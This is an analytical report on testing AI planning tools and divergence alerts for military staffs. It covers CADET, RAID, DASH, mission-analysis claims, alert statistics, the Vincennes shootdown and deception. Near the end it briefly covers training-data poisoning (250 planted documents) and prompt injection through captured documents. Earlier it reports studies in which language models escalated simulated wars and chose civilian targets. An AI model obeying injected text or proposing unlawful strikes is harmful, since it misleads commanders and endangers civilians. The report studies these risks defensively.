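CADET took a commander's outline of 2 to 20 main tasks and expanded it into a timetable of up to 500 detailed actions. This took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and an officer then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and correcting the result. Kott and colleagues claimed only that the tool gave a good indication of whether the outline was technically feasible, not that its plans were the best available. They added that the result depended heavily on the quality of the commander's outline.

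For the main comparison, researchers took five scenarios from past exercises and the timetables that human staffs had produced for them. Each timetable had taken four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. A retired officer made new timetables with CADET and edited them lightly, which took about 0.4 person-hours each. Nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded all the timetables from 0 to 10 without knowing that software had produced some of them. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET's timetables had the higher average grade in two scenarios, the lower in two, and an equal grade in the fifth.

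CADET used roughly one-fortieth of the labour that the human staffs did, and experienced officers rated the work about equally. But both started from the same outlines, so the test compared how well they filled in the details, not how well they chose a plan. The judges also graded the plans as documents, so a timetable that relied on a poor guess about the enemy could have received a good grade.

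In another experiment, eight Army officers with four hours' training worked in two groups, which took turns using the manual process and a planning system built around CADET. The officers using the software changed little in the plans it generated. The experimenters took this as a sign that the officers agreed with the plans, but it could equally have been automation bias. The experimenters could have told the two apart by planting a few errors in the plans.

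### RAID against a live enemy

The RAID experiments were a harder test of prediction, because the enemy was a group of people trying to win. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. A commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles through a simulated city, on missions such as defending buildings or rescuing an aircrew. Five experienced wargamers controlled 20 teams of insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. Every 15 minutes the game paused, and the commander received recommendations and a new forecast of the enemy's moves over the next half hour. RAID produced these in half of the games, and a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts produced them in the other half.

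The same commander played both versions of a scenario, several days apart and in varying order. Nobody told the insurgent players which version they were facing, and in interviews afterwards they could not identify it.

Commanders scored higher on average with RAID than with the staff, and they did better with it in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. If RAID and the staff had been equally good, RAID would still have won 11 or more pairs about 24% of the time by chance. The count is good evidence that RAID met the programme's goal of matching the staff, but weak evidence that it was better. RAID also predicted the enemy's future positions more accurately than the staff did, and it was quicker to identify developments that mattered to the operation.

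A major limit on these results is that both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, which Ownby and Kott compare to chess. The software had to predict the enemy's next actions but did not have to locate its units. The programme planned to cut the initial intelligence to about 25% in later phases and to extend the forecasts from 30 minutes to five hours. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) reports that the programme went on to test successive versions, with 20 to 30 games in each experiment.

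The published design also had no games in which the commander worked alone. Ownby and Kott point out that a commander at this level would not normally have a dedicated staff during the battle. A comparison with an unaided commander would have shown how much the forecasts helped. Without it, a tie between RAID and the staff could mean that both were very useful or that neither made much difference to the outcome.

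### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force said that in the first, software made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, DASH 2, developers had two weeks to build tools for matching weapons and aircraft to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

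Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the generated plans were not completely viable. The faults were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if the human planners' plans had about as many faults. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and Henley writes that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

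The volume of plans may be a bigger problem for a supervisor than the error rate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of those 300 were valid, 90 would be bad. A reviewer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours for a single problem. The software would therefore have to rank or filter the plans, and the reviewer would see only the top few. Testers would then have to check whether the filter removes the bad plans and whether it also removes good but unusual ones.

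DASH 3 set harder problems that involved several military services, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, against 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons to treat this comparison with caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, and one, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work on unclassified substitutes for their usual networks.

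The company behind the 97% had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing into a form its tool could process, help that the people did not have. The figure is also the best result among the competing tools, and the Air Force's account omits the others' results and the number of plans behind either percentage. A headquarters that bought one of the other tools, or gave the winning one untidy data, could expect worse results.

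DASH 3 also left the weather problem largely untested. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The experiment shows that software can handle a mass of unfamiliar data better than hurried people can, which is an advantage in a joint headquarters, but it doesn't show how the same tool would compare with an experienced crew doing its usual job. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework.

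These were prototypes from 2025, and later tools are probably better. The Air Force finished another DASH experiment in September 2026, with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) mentions data on the operators' workload but gives no figures on plan quality.

### Where the 36% figure comes from

Publicity for Thunderforge, the Pentagon's planning prototype, includes a claim that AI agents make planning 36% faster. The most specific version is in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook. According to the summary, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as control groups'.

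Mission analysis is the step in which a staff works out what its orders require, what it knows and what limits it faces, before anyone proposes a course of action. But Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the eBook, applies the 36% figure for this step to "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes a quarter of total planning time, shortening it by 36% saves only 9% overall.

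The research organisation's report does not appear to be public, and neither page names the organisation or gives the number of teams, their task or who graded the results. The use of control groups is encouraging, and a gain of 36% is modest enough to be believable. So far, though, the figure is a vendor's claim about one early step, and it does not measure whether the resulting plans would work. Scale AI's own staff are more careful in *Agentic Warfare*, where Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that the Pentagon must still learn where AI adds value in planning "and where it does not".

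*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test of mission analysis at the US Army's staff college. Fourteen students used the usual methods, while two others used AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. The article reports that the agents brought gains in efficiency and written products, and concludes that people still need to oversee them. Because the test had only one team using each approach, the results may be due as much to the particular students as to the software.

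### Language models in simulated conflict

A plan can be feasible and likely to succeed and still be unlawful, or start a larger war than the commander intended. Concern about this grew after a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the governments of imaginary countries. All five escalated the conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now out of date, and the study simulated governments rather than military staffs.

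Drinkall examined targeting more directly by running 90 simulated crises, set in three regions of the world, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose the countries' actions over many turns. He counted attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war prohibit, and scored the civilian harm in the actions the models chose. All three models selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so a headquarters' choice of model may affect how often it has to reject an unlawful proposal.

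The average harm score also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that uses only one plan from a model would not detect this increase. A supervisor might also miss it if they check the first few plans closely, find them acceptable and then check later ones less carefully.

The benchmark is better evidence that models need this kind of test than of how any current tool would perform. Newer models have replaced all three that Drinkall tested, and he used the versions sold to the public, without the adjustments a military supplier might make. He says the results do not predict how such adapted systems would behave. The models also acted on their own, with no officer to reject a proposal, and the study compared them with one another rather than with human planners, who also sometimes choose unlawful targets.

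There is good reason to test adapted models separately, because some are already meant for planning. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI trained further for military work, including generating courses of action. That training could have made the model more or less likely to propose civilian targets. A buyer could find out by running the same crises with the adapted model and counting the civilian targets again.

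## Alerting operators when events depart from the prediction

A divergence alert warns that observed events no longer fit what someone predicted or planned. For example, a fuel column might be able to use a valley road safely only if an enemy company is still in its village at minute 30. A staff that sends a drone to check is watching for divergence manually. Software can watch for hundreds of such departures at once, but it can also interrupt people so often that they stop paying attention.

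### From expectation to interruption

An alert requires a prediction specific enough for reports to contradict, such as "the lead truck crosses the river bridge at 12:20". The software compares the prediction with reports as they arrive. If the truck crosses at 12:26, the prediction is off by six minutes.

A six-minute delay may be ordinary variation, so the software divides the gap by the typical spread of such gaps, usually their standard deviation. If the standard deviation on this road is four minutes, the standardised gap is 1.5, and about one column in 15 would be at least that late under normal conditions. If it is two minutes, the standardised gap is 3, and only about one column in 740 would be that late. The spread has to come from the same prediction region, or the software will treat ordinary delays in the hills as unusual.

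The last step is deciding whether to alert an operator, which depends on a departure's consequences as well as its size. *Adaptive Plan Monitoring Systems for Military Decision Support* (Allen and McCormick) describes a Lockheed Martin monitor for air operations that rates both the severity of a departure and its effect on the wider plan. An aircraft that drifts a few metres out of its corridor, for example, is off plan but harmless. *Plan Maintenance for Continuous Execution Management* (McCormick, Belov and colleagues, 2010) describes a related system for more than 300 interdependent missions. If a tanker aircraft turns back with a fault, its refuelling task will never happen, so the software can mark the missions that depend on it as failed, whereas a monitor that only compared times would keep waiting for the task.

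### Small gaps that add up

Some divergences build up slowly. Suppose five consecutive reports show the column behind schedule, with standardised gaps of 0.3, 1.2, 1.8, 1.5 and 2.1. An alarm that checks each report separately against a limit of 3 would not sound, even though five delays in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

The software detects departures from the prediction by keeping a running total, S. After each report, it adds the new gap to S and subtracts 0.5 so that small delays don't accumulate. If the result is negative, it resets S to zero. The formula is S = max(0, previous S + gap − 0.5), and the software raises an alarm when S reaches 4.

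| Report | Gap | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.6 (alarm) |

Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the column's true delay settles at one standard deviation, the running total takes about eight reports on average to raise an alarm, and the single-report limit takes about 44. The price is more false alarms, with one roughly every 340 reports instead of every 740. (These figures assume independent reports and bell-shaped errors. Successive radar sweeps of one aircraft tend to share their errors, which makes false alarms more common.)

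The running total can be slower to trigger an alert when something changes abruptly. A single gap of 3.2 would exceed the single-report limit but raise a total of zero only to 2.7. A monitor can run both tests, but this produces a few more false alarms.

### What an interruption costs

Setting an alert threshold requires judging how much worse it is to miss a real divergence than to interrupt the operator needlessly. Suppose a needless interruption does one unit of harm and a miss does 19. If the chance that a divergence is real is *p*, the expected harm is 19*p* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from interrupting. These are equal when *p* is 1/20, so the software should alert above 5%. If a miss does only three units of harm, the threshold rises to 25%.

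Of every 100 alerts issued at a probability of exactly 5%, 95 would be needless. An officer may therefore be right that most alerts are false even when the threshold is correct. But the rule works only if the probability is calibrated and someone can still act on the alert. A warning that reaches the fuel column after the last junction before the ridge is much less useful than one that arrives ten minutes earlier.

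The rule also treats each interruption in isolation. Suppose software tests 200 tracks once a minute, and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The software will then raise an average of 12 false alarms an hour. If two real divergences also occur in that hour and the software catches both, only two of the 14 alerts are real, because the base rate of real divergences is so low.

The running total would do worse, producing about 36 false alarms an hour across the 200 tracks at an alarm level of 4. Raising the level to 5 would cut this to about 13, but detecting a delay of one standard deviation would then take about ten reports instead of eight. An alarm level that suits one convoy may be far too low for an air picture with hundreds of tracks.

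### Execution Assistants and the value of an alert

SRI International, a research institute in California, built software called Execution Assistants to decide which departures were worth a soldier's attention. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, distinguish the value of information from the "value of an alert". A useful report may not justify an interruption if the officer is busy with something more important. Conversely, a fact the officer learned an hour ago may deserve a reminder just before a decision that depends on it.

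SRI had no model of how busy the officer was or what they already knew, so it used the history of past alerts as a substitute. After a warning about an enemy threat, the assistant held back similar warnings about it for 90 seconds, and for friendly units the interval was 120 seconds. After 12 minutes, it stopped counting an alert as a reason to stay silent, since the officer might have forgotten it. By default, it ignored delays under 30 seconds and deviations in position under 150 metres. Users could change these settings, and a plan could tighten them for a closely timed task.

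In a simulated Army operation, the most detailed 90 minutes produced more than 45,000 events. The battalion's software assistant issued 73 alerts in that time, an average of one every 74 seconds. A company's assistant issued 36, and a platoon's issued seven. SRI's researchers and their military experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted, and none of those with the highest priority. They concluded that the software had missed no important situation.

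This is good evidence that the filter worked, but the evaluators only rated the alerts and did not measure how well a commander fought with them. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm performance. Even if every alert is justified, one every 74 seconds is a lot for someone who is also running a battle.

### Crystal Ball and the futures nobody listed

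DARPA's Deep Green programme had a component called Crystal Ball to track which of its simulated futures was coming true. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, written before the programme began, describes how officers would supply options for both sides and another component would simulate many ways they could play out. As reports came in, Crystal Ball would update the likelihood of each future. If a bad one began to overtake a good one, it would alert the commander to prepare new options. It would also drop futures that had become unlikely and flag approaching decisions, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*.

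The fuel column shows how re-weighting works. The tool gives an 80% chance that the enemy company stays put, so the odds of a move are 1 to 4. Drone footage then shows two vehicles leaving the village. Suppose this is six times as likely if the company is moving as if it is staying. The odds of a move become 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. Suppose instead that the footage shows parked vehicles and sleeping crews, which is six times as likely if the company is staying as if it is moving. The chance of a move then falls to 4%.

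Re-weighting cannot correct for an enemy action that isn't on the list of futures, however many reports arrive, because the probabilities of the listed futures always add up to 100%. If the company stays put but has mined the road, every drone image of parked vehicles raises the probability the software gives to the valley being safe. One remedy is to add a future called "none of these" and alert the operator when all the listed futures fit the reports badly.

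Colonel John Surdu, who ran Deep Green, said at the outset that he did not know how much warning the system would give, and that the amount would be one of the programme's measures of success. No public result appears to show whether it gave enough. The programme's interface for entering plans by sketch and speech moved towards use in the Army and the Marine Corps. BAE Systems, which had led Deep Green's development, kept Crystal Ball's calculations in a smaller project.

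### BAE's search for the right moment to replan

BAE Systems' *Probabilistic Deviation Detection and Optimal Thresholds* (2014) describes a project that tested deviation alerts in StarCraft, a commercial strategy game. An Air Force planning program chose plans from a library of past games. An early version picked a new plan after every update, which caused what BAE calls "thrashing". The forces kept switching between plans and never finished preparing for any.

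BAE's software instead compared two explanations for each report: the game was still following the plan, or it had departed from it. For each type of unit, the software calculated how much better the observed number fitted the first explanation than the second. It multiplied the results and called for a new plan if the product crossed a threshold. Experts on the game set how much each shortage mattered, since losing a few cheap workers is normal but losing a battlecruiser is not.

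The multiplication assumes that the counts are independent, which BAE acknowledges may be untrue. In a convoy, for example, ten missing trucks may cause a fuel shortage. If each observation is five times as likely when the convoy is off plan as when it is on plan, the software will treat the pair as 25 times as likely, even if the missing trucks caused the shortage.

The program won 13 of 22 games with the alerts and 10 of 26 with one fixed plan per game. If the two methods were equally good, replanning would do at least this well by chance about 13% of the time. The comparison also can't show that the alerts themselves were useful, because replanning every ten minutes might have worked just as well. BAE Systems likewise found it hard to conclude that its method beat other ways of replanning, and reported that the benefit depended heavily on the library containing a better plan to switch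 to. Some attacks also came so suddenly that the defenders had no time to use a new plan.

### Displays that show the trend

Another approach is to show people a divergence as it develops, before it sets off an alarm. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) reports on monitoring in industrial plants and among operators of uncrewed military vehicles. Both groups worked from screens crowded with current values and had invented ways to track change. Military operators circled important values on their screens and wrote the starting figures beside them.

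Smallman and Cook's solution for plants was a small symbol called a Trendicon. A bar shows how far a value is from normal, a triangle shows which way it is moving, and a bold outline means it is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the value reaches the alarm limit. They adapted the idea into a prototype board for supervising several military missions, with one row for each. In their example, the board shows a communications mission becoming less resilient, projects that the problem will become critical, and lists the weather as a likely reason.

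Smallman and Cook report no controlled test of either display, but they summarise earlier Navy experiments that support part of the idea. People watching a live picture of naval airspace were poor at noticing important changes, especially after an interruption, and an instant-replay tool made them worse. A display in which software picked out the changes worked far better, but participants underestimated how useful it was. A headquarters that relied on its officers' opinions to choose between these displays might therefore pick the less effective one.

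Trend displays can also miss changes, because they track only the indicators that someone selected. If nobody chose to track traffic leaving the village, steady grey symbols on the screen are no evidence that the company is still there.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

People adjust how often they respond to an alarm according to how reliable it has been. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave students a task to do while alarms sounded, some of them false. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter.

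That undermines the cost rule, which assumes that someone responds to every alert. Suppose a sensitive setting produces 40 alerts, ten of them for real divergences. If officers respond to a quarter of the alerts and can't tell which are real, they will catch two or three divergences. If a stricter setting produces 12 alerts, eight of them real, and officers respond to two thirds, they will catch about five. Officers therefore catch more divergences with the stricter setting, even though the software detects fewer.

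Misses and false alarms do different kinds of harm. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested 32 students who did a tracking task while an aid warned them of faults. When the aid often missed faults, the students mainly trusted its silence less and kept checking for themselves. When it often gave false alarms, they trusted its silence less and also responded less to its warnings. False alarms hurt their overall performance more than misses did.

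Wickens and colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. They had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers who can see both aircraft on a radar screen can also quickly judge whether an alert is real. A military officer who sees only "plan deviation, 62%" has no such way to check it, and after many false alerts may be more likely to ignore true ones or react to them slowly.

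How many false alarms people will tolerate also depends on their work. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of the alarms were false, and consider that rate unacceptable on a battlefield. For a military staff, the useful test would be to vary the false-alarm rate during an exercise and count how many real divergences the staff catches.

### Chance, sensor, enemy or model

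An alert shows only that events have departed from the prediction. The operator has to work out why, because each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | One odd report, then normal ones | Wait for the next report, if there is time | Carry on |
| Faulty sensor or data | One source disagrees with the others | Ask a different kind of sensor, and check the age of the data | Set that source aside |
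| Changed enemy | Separate sources agree, and only the enemy forecasts are off | Look for the same change in nearby enemy units | Reconsider the plan |
| Failing model | Forecasts of one kind go wrong in many places | Score recent forecasts, including some that the enemy can't affect | Stop using the tool for that kind of forecast |

Operators should confirm a report with a source that doesn't share the first source's faults. If a drone and a ground radar both send their reports through a computer whose clock is wrong, their agreement proves little. If the report concerns a bridge, a telephone call to someone who can see it is better evidence than more updates from the same feed.

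In BAE's tests, one divergence from the prediction arose because two programs counted soldiers differently. The program that counted soldiers included those inside bunkers, but the program that carried out the plan did not. The second program kept building more soldiers, and the gap between the two counts grew. Nothing about the enemy had changed, so a staff that treated the divergence as enemy action would have replaced a sound plan and seen the same alert under the next one.

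A change in enemy behavior and a failing model are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because new enemy tactics can cause both. If one of ten enemy companies behaves unexpectedly but forecasts for the other nine are still good, the model probably still works. If forecasts for most of the ten fail in the same week, the model needs retraining, whatever the reason. Operators can also check forecasts for friendly convoys on the same roads. If enemy units and friendly convoys are both later than predicted, mud is a better explanation than a new enemy tactic.

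McCormick and colleagues built their monitor for JAGUAR, a DARPA programme whose software used deviations in two ways. One component sent them to the planner so that it could repair the current plan. Another compared them with the underlying models and alerted operators when a model no longer matched actual performance. Without the second component, staff could spend weeks repairing plans that all relied on, for example, the same outdated fuel-consumption figure.

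These checks begin only when events appear to depart from the prediction, so an enemy who keeps events looking as predicted triggers no alert.

### Replanning and falling back

Even a real divergence doesn't always justify a new plan. The staff has to compare the likely outcomes of the present plan and the alternative, including the drawbacks of switching. After the drone sees two vehicles leave the village, the 60% chance of a move to the ridge gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 1 = 15.4 trucks in the valley. The column would still lose only four on the coast road, so it should turn back. If the chance of a move has fallen to 4%, the expected loss in the valley is about two trucks and the column can go on.

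If the column turns back above 12.5% and resumes below 12.5%, small changes in the estimate could make it reverse direction repeatedly. The staff should also prevent this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds. For example, the column might return to the valley only if the chance falls below 5% and there is still time. A commander can also set a point after which only a much larger danger would justify another change.

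Falling back means relying less on the tool while keeping the operation going. At the coastal air base, officers might switch off the forecast of intent and keep the track display, or have the software show evidence without recommending a battery. It makes sense to write down in advance what triggers the fallback and who may order it, because people with 80 seconds left won't have time to design one. They also need to practice it, because a paper map is a poor fallback for a staff that has never fought from one.

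### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses those recordings and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes from first detection to impact.

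The aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. Standing orders required the crew to label any track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, an operator picked up a single transponder reply on a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the report of an F-14 spread over the ship's internal voice circuits. The recorded system data contained only an ordinary air-traffic code. The military reply may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport. Another operator queried the aircraft again and received only the ordinary code. This was the right check, and the result suggested that the first reading was faulty, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

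The altitude error came later. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 nautical miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. The tapes show it at 8,400 feet and 12,950 feet at those distances. Another man repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the altitude on his console but did not check it. He said of the men reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain watched could not display altitude in real time.

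Some signs suggested that the aircraft might be civilian. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing and judged that it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed that Vincennes's crew had better information than he did and kept his assessment to himself.

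Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misread evidence that doesn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command later gave a more mechanical explanation. Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides was using. The old number was reassigned to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

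The 1988 timeline partly supports this. It shows track 4474 reappearing as a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes opening it for five seconds while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, though its real speed was about 380. The mix-up explains those memories better than stress does. But the system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator opened it, apparently before the last reports of descent reached the captain. The investigation also attributes those reports to a man who kept interrupting, not to someone answering the captain's question. The mix-up and stress may each be part of the explanation.

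The ship's combat system measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, and people supplied the label "F-14". The system was never meant to identify aircraft types, according to a statement from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff included in the Department of Defense investigation. The record therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the system. The case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, but much better evidence that a correct measurement is of little use if nobody compares it with what the crew believes.

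An alert might have compared the crew's label with the aircraft's behaviour. The ship had rules for warning about inbound aircraft at certain distances, but the published ones did not include this comparison. Software programmed with a simple pattern for an attacking F-14, such as a descent in the last 20 miles, would have detected a growing gap between that pattern and the aircraft's flight. At 10 miles, the remembered altitude and the recorded one differed by more than 5,000 feet.

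Such an alert might not have prevented the shootdown. A climbing aircraft can still be attacking, and this one was flying towards the ship without answering its warnings. The first report that it was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The Chairman thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have determined that decision, while the head of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Both agreed that the crew needed more help under stress. The Chairman recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, which is roughly what the triangle in a Trendicon shows.

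### Displaying the evidence on both sides

After the shootdown, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Jeffrey Morrison, Susan Hutchins and others in the programme built prototype displays for a ship's command centre. One panel let an officer select an explanation for a track and see the evidence for and against it, along with the assumptions needed to keep believing it.

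For Flight 655, the evidence for an F-14 would have included the military airfield, the unanswered warnings and the single military reply. The evidence against it would have included the steady climb, the ordinary transponder code, the position inside a civil air corridor and the absence of any fighter radar signal. To keep believing the aircraft was an F-14, the officer would have had to assume that it was imitating an airliner. Unlike an alarm, the panel doesn't require software to decide which explanation is right, and it gives the officer specific facts to check.

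The researchers tested the prototype with eight experienced Navy command teams, who worked through demanding scenarios with and without it. With the prototype, the teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The increase in defensive actions matters because a display that raised doubts about every threat might have made officers too slow to defend the ship.

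The test involved only eight teams, and they used all the displays together, so it can't show how much the evidence panel contributed. The panel's usefulness also depends on the quality of its inputs. On Vincennes, it would have listed the stray military reply as evidence for an F-14 unless someone had noticed that the signal might have come from another aircraft.

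## Guarding against manipulated predictions

The military transponder reply that misled the crew of USS Vincennes was probably an accident, but an enemy who knows that a headquarters acts on predictions has a reason to supply misleading evidence on purpose. In the fuel-column example, the staff sends its trucks through the valley when the tool predicts with high confidence that the enemy company will stay in its village. An enemy who makes the village look quiet while the company moves to the ridge destroys 25 trucks instead of one.

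An adversary gains more from fooling a model when many headquarters use the same software. Every US combatant command, for example, has the Maven Smart System. A ruse that fools a model will probably work wherever that model runs, whereas different intelligence officers may not all fall for the same ruse.

### Where manipulation enters

Decoys and staged behaviour can create a false picture even when the sensors and software work correctly. In 2022 Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and the Washington Post reported that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Staged behaviour can go on for months. Egypt held repeated large exercises near the Suez Canal before the war of October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise until hours before the attack. A tool trained on that record would have correctly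 predicted the earlier exercises and then made the same mistake about the final build-up.

An intruder or insider can also alter data between the sensor and the screen, for example by changing a track's label from friendly to hostile. *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (Autrey, 2001) points out that network defences control who gets in and how data travel but do not examine what the data mean. If an intruder gets past these defences, users have to notice that something is wrong.

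Corrupted training material affects a model before anyone uses it. The model may pass its tests and fail only in the kind of case the enemy chose. A huge training set offers little protection. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give language models of very different sizes a hidden fault. An enemy may not need access to the training files. If a supplier retrains a tool on recent operations, the tool also learns from any routine the enemy staged during them.

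Language models add another risk because they process captured documents, intercepted messages and news reports. These texts can contain false claims, which would also mislead a human reader. They can also contain wording that the model treats as an instruction, because it receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove this weakness. The consequences are worse with software agents, which can act on what they read before anyone reviews it.

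### Why a good deception raises no alarm

A competent deceiver makes reports fit the prediction, so an alert designed to detect differences between the two does not trigger. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used a fictitious army, dummy equipment and false radio traffic to suggest an invasion near Calais, where many German commanders already expected one. The false reports matched the German forecast, so they gave nobody a reason to question it.

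The same problem affects the drone footage of the village. Footage of parked vehicles cut the chance of a move from 20% to 4%, because such footage was six times as likely if the company was staying. That calculation assumed that nobody would stage the scene. Suppose an enemy who moves leaves convincing decoys behind half the time. After a move, the relative likelihood of the footage is then 6 with decoys, the same as if the company had stayed, and 1 without them, for an average of 3.5. The odds of a move are therefore 1 × 3.5 to 4 × 6, or a chance of about 13%. That is just above the 12.5% limit for using the valley, so the possibility of decoys is enough to send the column along the coast.

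No report contradicts the prediction in this example. The decision changes only because someone estimated how often the enemy would stage the scene. That estimate is hard to make because records may omit the decoys that worked best.

An enemy can also produce false alerts, for instance by sending two vehicles out of the village whenever a column forms up. After several wasted detours, the staff may raise the alert threshold or stop responding.

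### Three reports from one source

Suppose the staff has three reports that the company is still in the village: a symbol on the shared map, a paragraph in the morning intelligence summary, and a language model's answer to an officer's question. If the reports were independent, and each was six times as likely when the company was staying as when it was moving, all three together would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as likely. The chance of a move would fall from 20% to about 0.1%.

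But suppose an analyst marked the map from one drone video, a second analyst wrote the summary from the map, and the language model based its answer on the summary. The summary and the answer would be the same whether or not the video was genuine, so they add no evidence. The chance of a move is still 4%, about 35 times what the staff believes. If the video shows decoys, all three reports are wrong.

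A drone, a satellite and a scout with binoculars can all mistake the same wooden vehicles for real ones, so using separate sensors does not always prevent deception. It is harder to fool different kinds of intelligence collection at once, because a decoy that looks right may not give off the right heat or radio signals. Doyle (2025) lists the five main kinds that US intelligence agencies use (imagery and mapping, open sources, signals, physical measurements and human sources) and cites a specialist who advises using several against the same target.

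### Whether operators notice

In the early 2000s, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology tested whether people notice altered information in a simulated command post. In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001) had 56 operators of AWACS, the US Air Force's radar aircraft, use simulated uncrewed aircraft to defend an area. He told them that the software was completely accurate but that an enemy might attack the network, and that they could ask a radar aircraft to verify any track. Five minutes in, all the operators received a message about an attempted attack, and about ten seconds later two new tracks appeared. For half of the operators, one was a friendly aircraft labelled hostile and the other a hostile aircraft labelled friendly.

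Twenty operators shot down the friendly aircraft. Only three doubted the label, and all three asked for verification and learned that it was wrong. Some of the others said afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could. The scoring system also deducted points for asking, and a real headquarters that judged its officers by speed might informally penalize them for it too.

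Fields then simplified the task for 38 officers, who rated their confidence in each hostile label from 1 to 5. For some of them, he mislabelled four friendly aircraft as hostile. The false labels had no measurable effect on these officers' average confidence. However, officers were supposed to check the display against messages from radar sites, which gave the same false labels, so even careful officers had no discrepancy to find until after they had fired. The average also included ratings from before the false labels appeared, which would partly mask any later drop.

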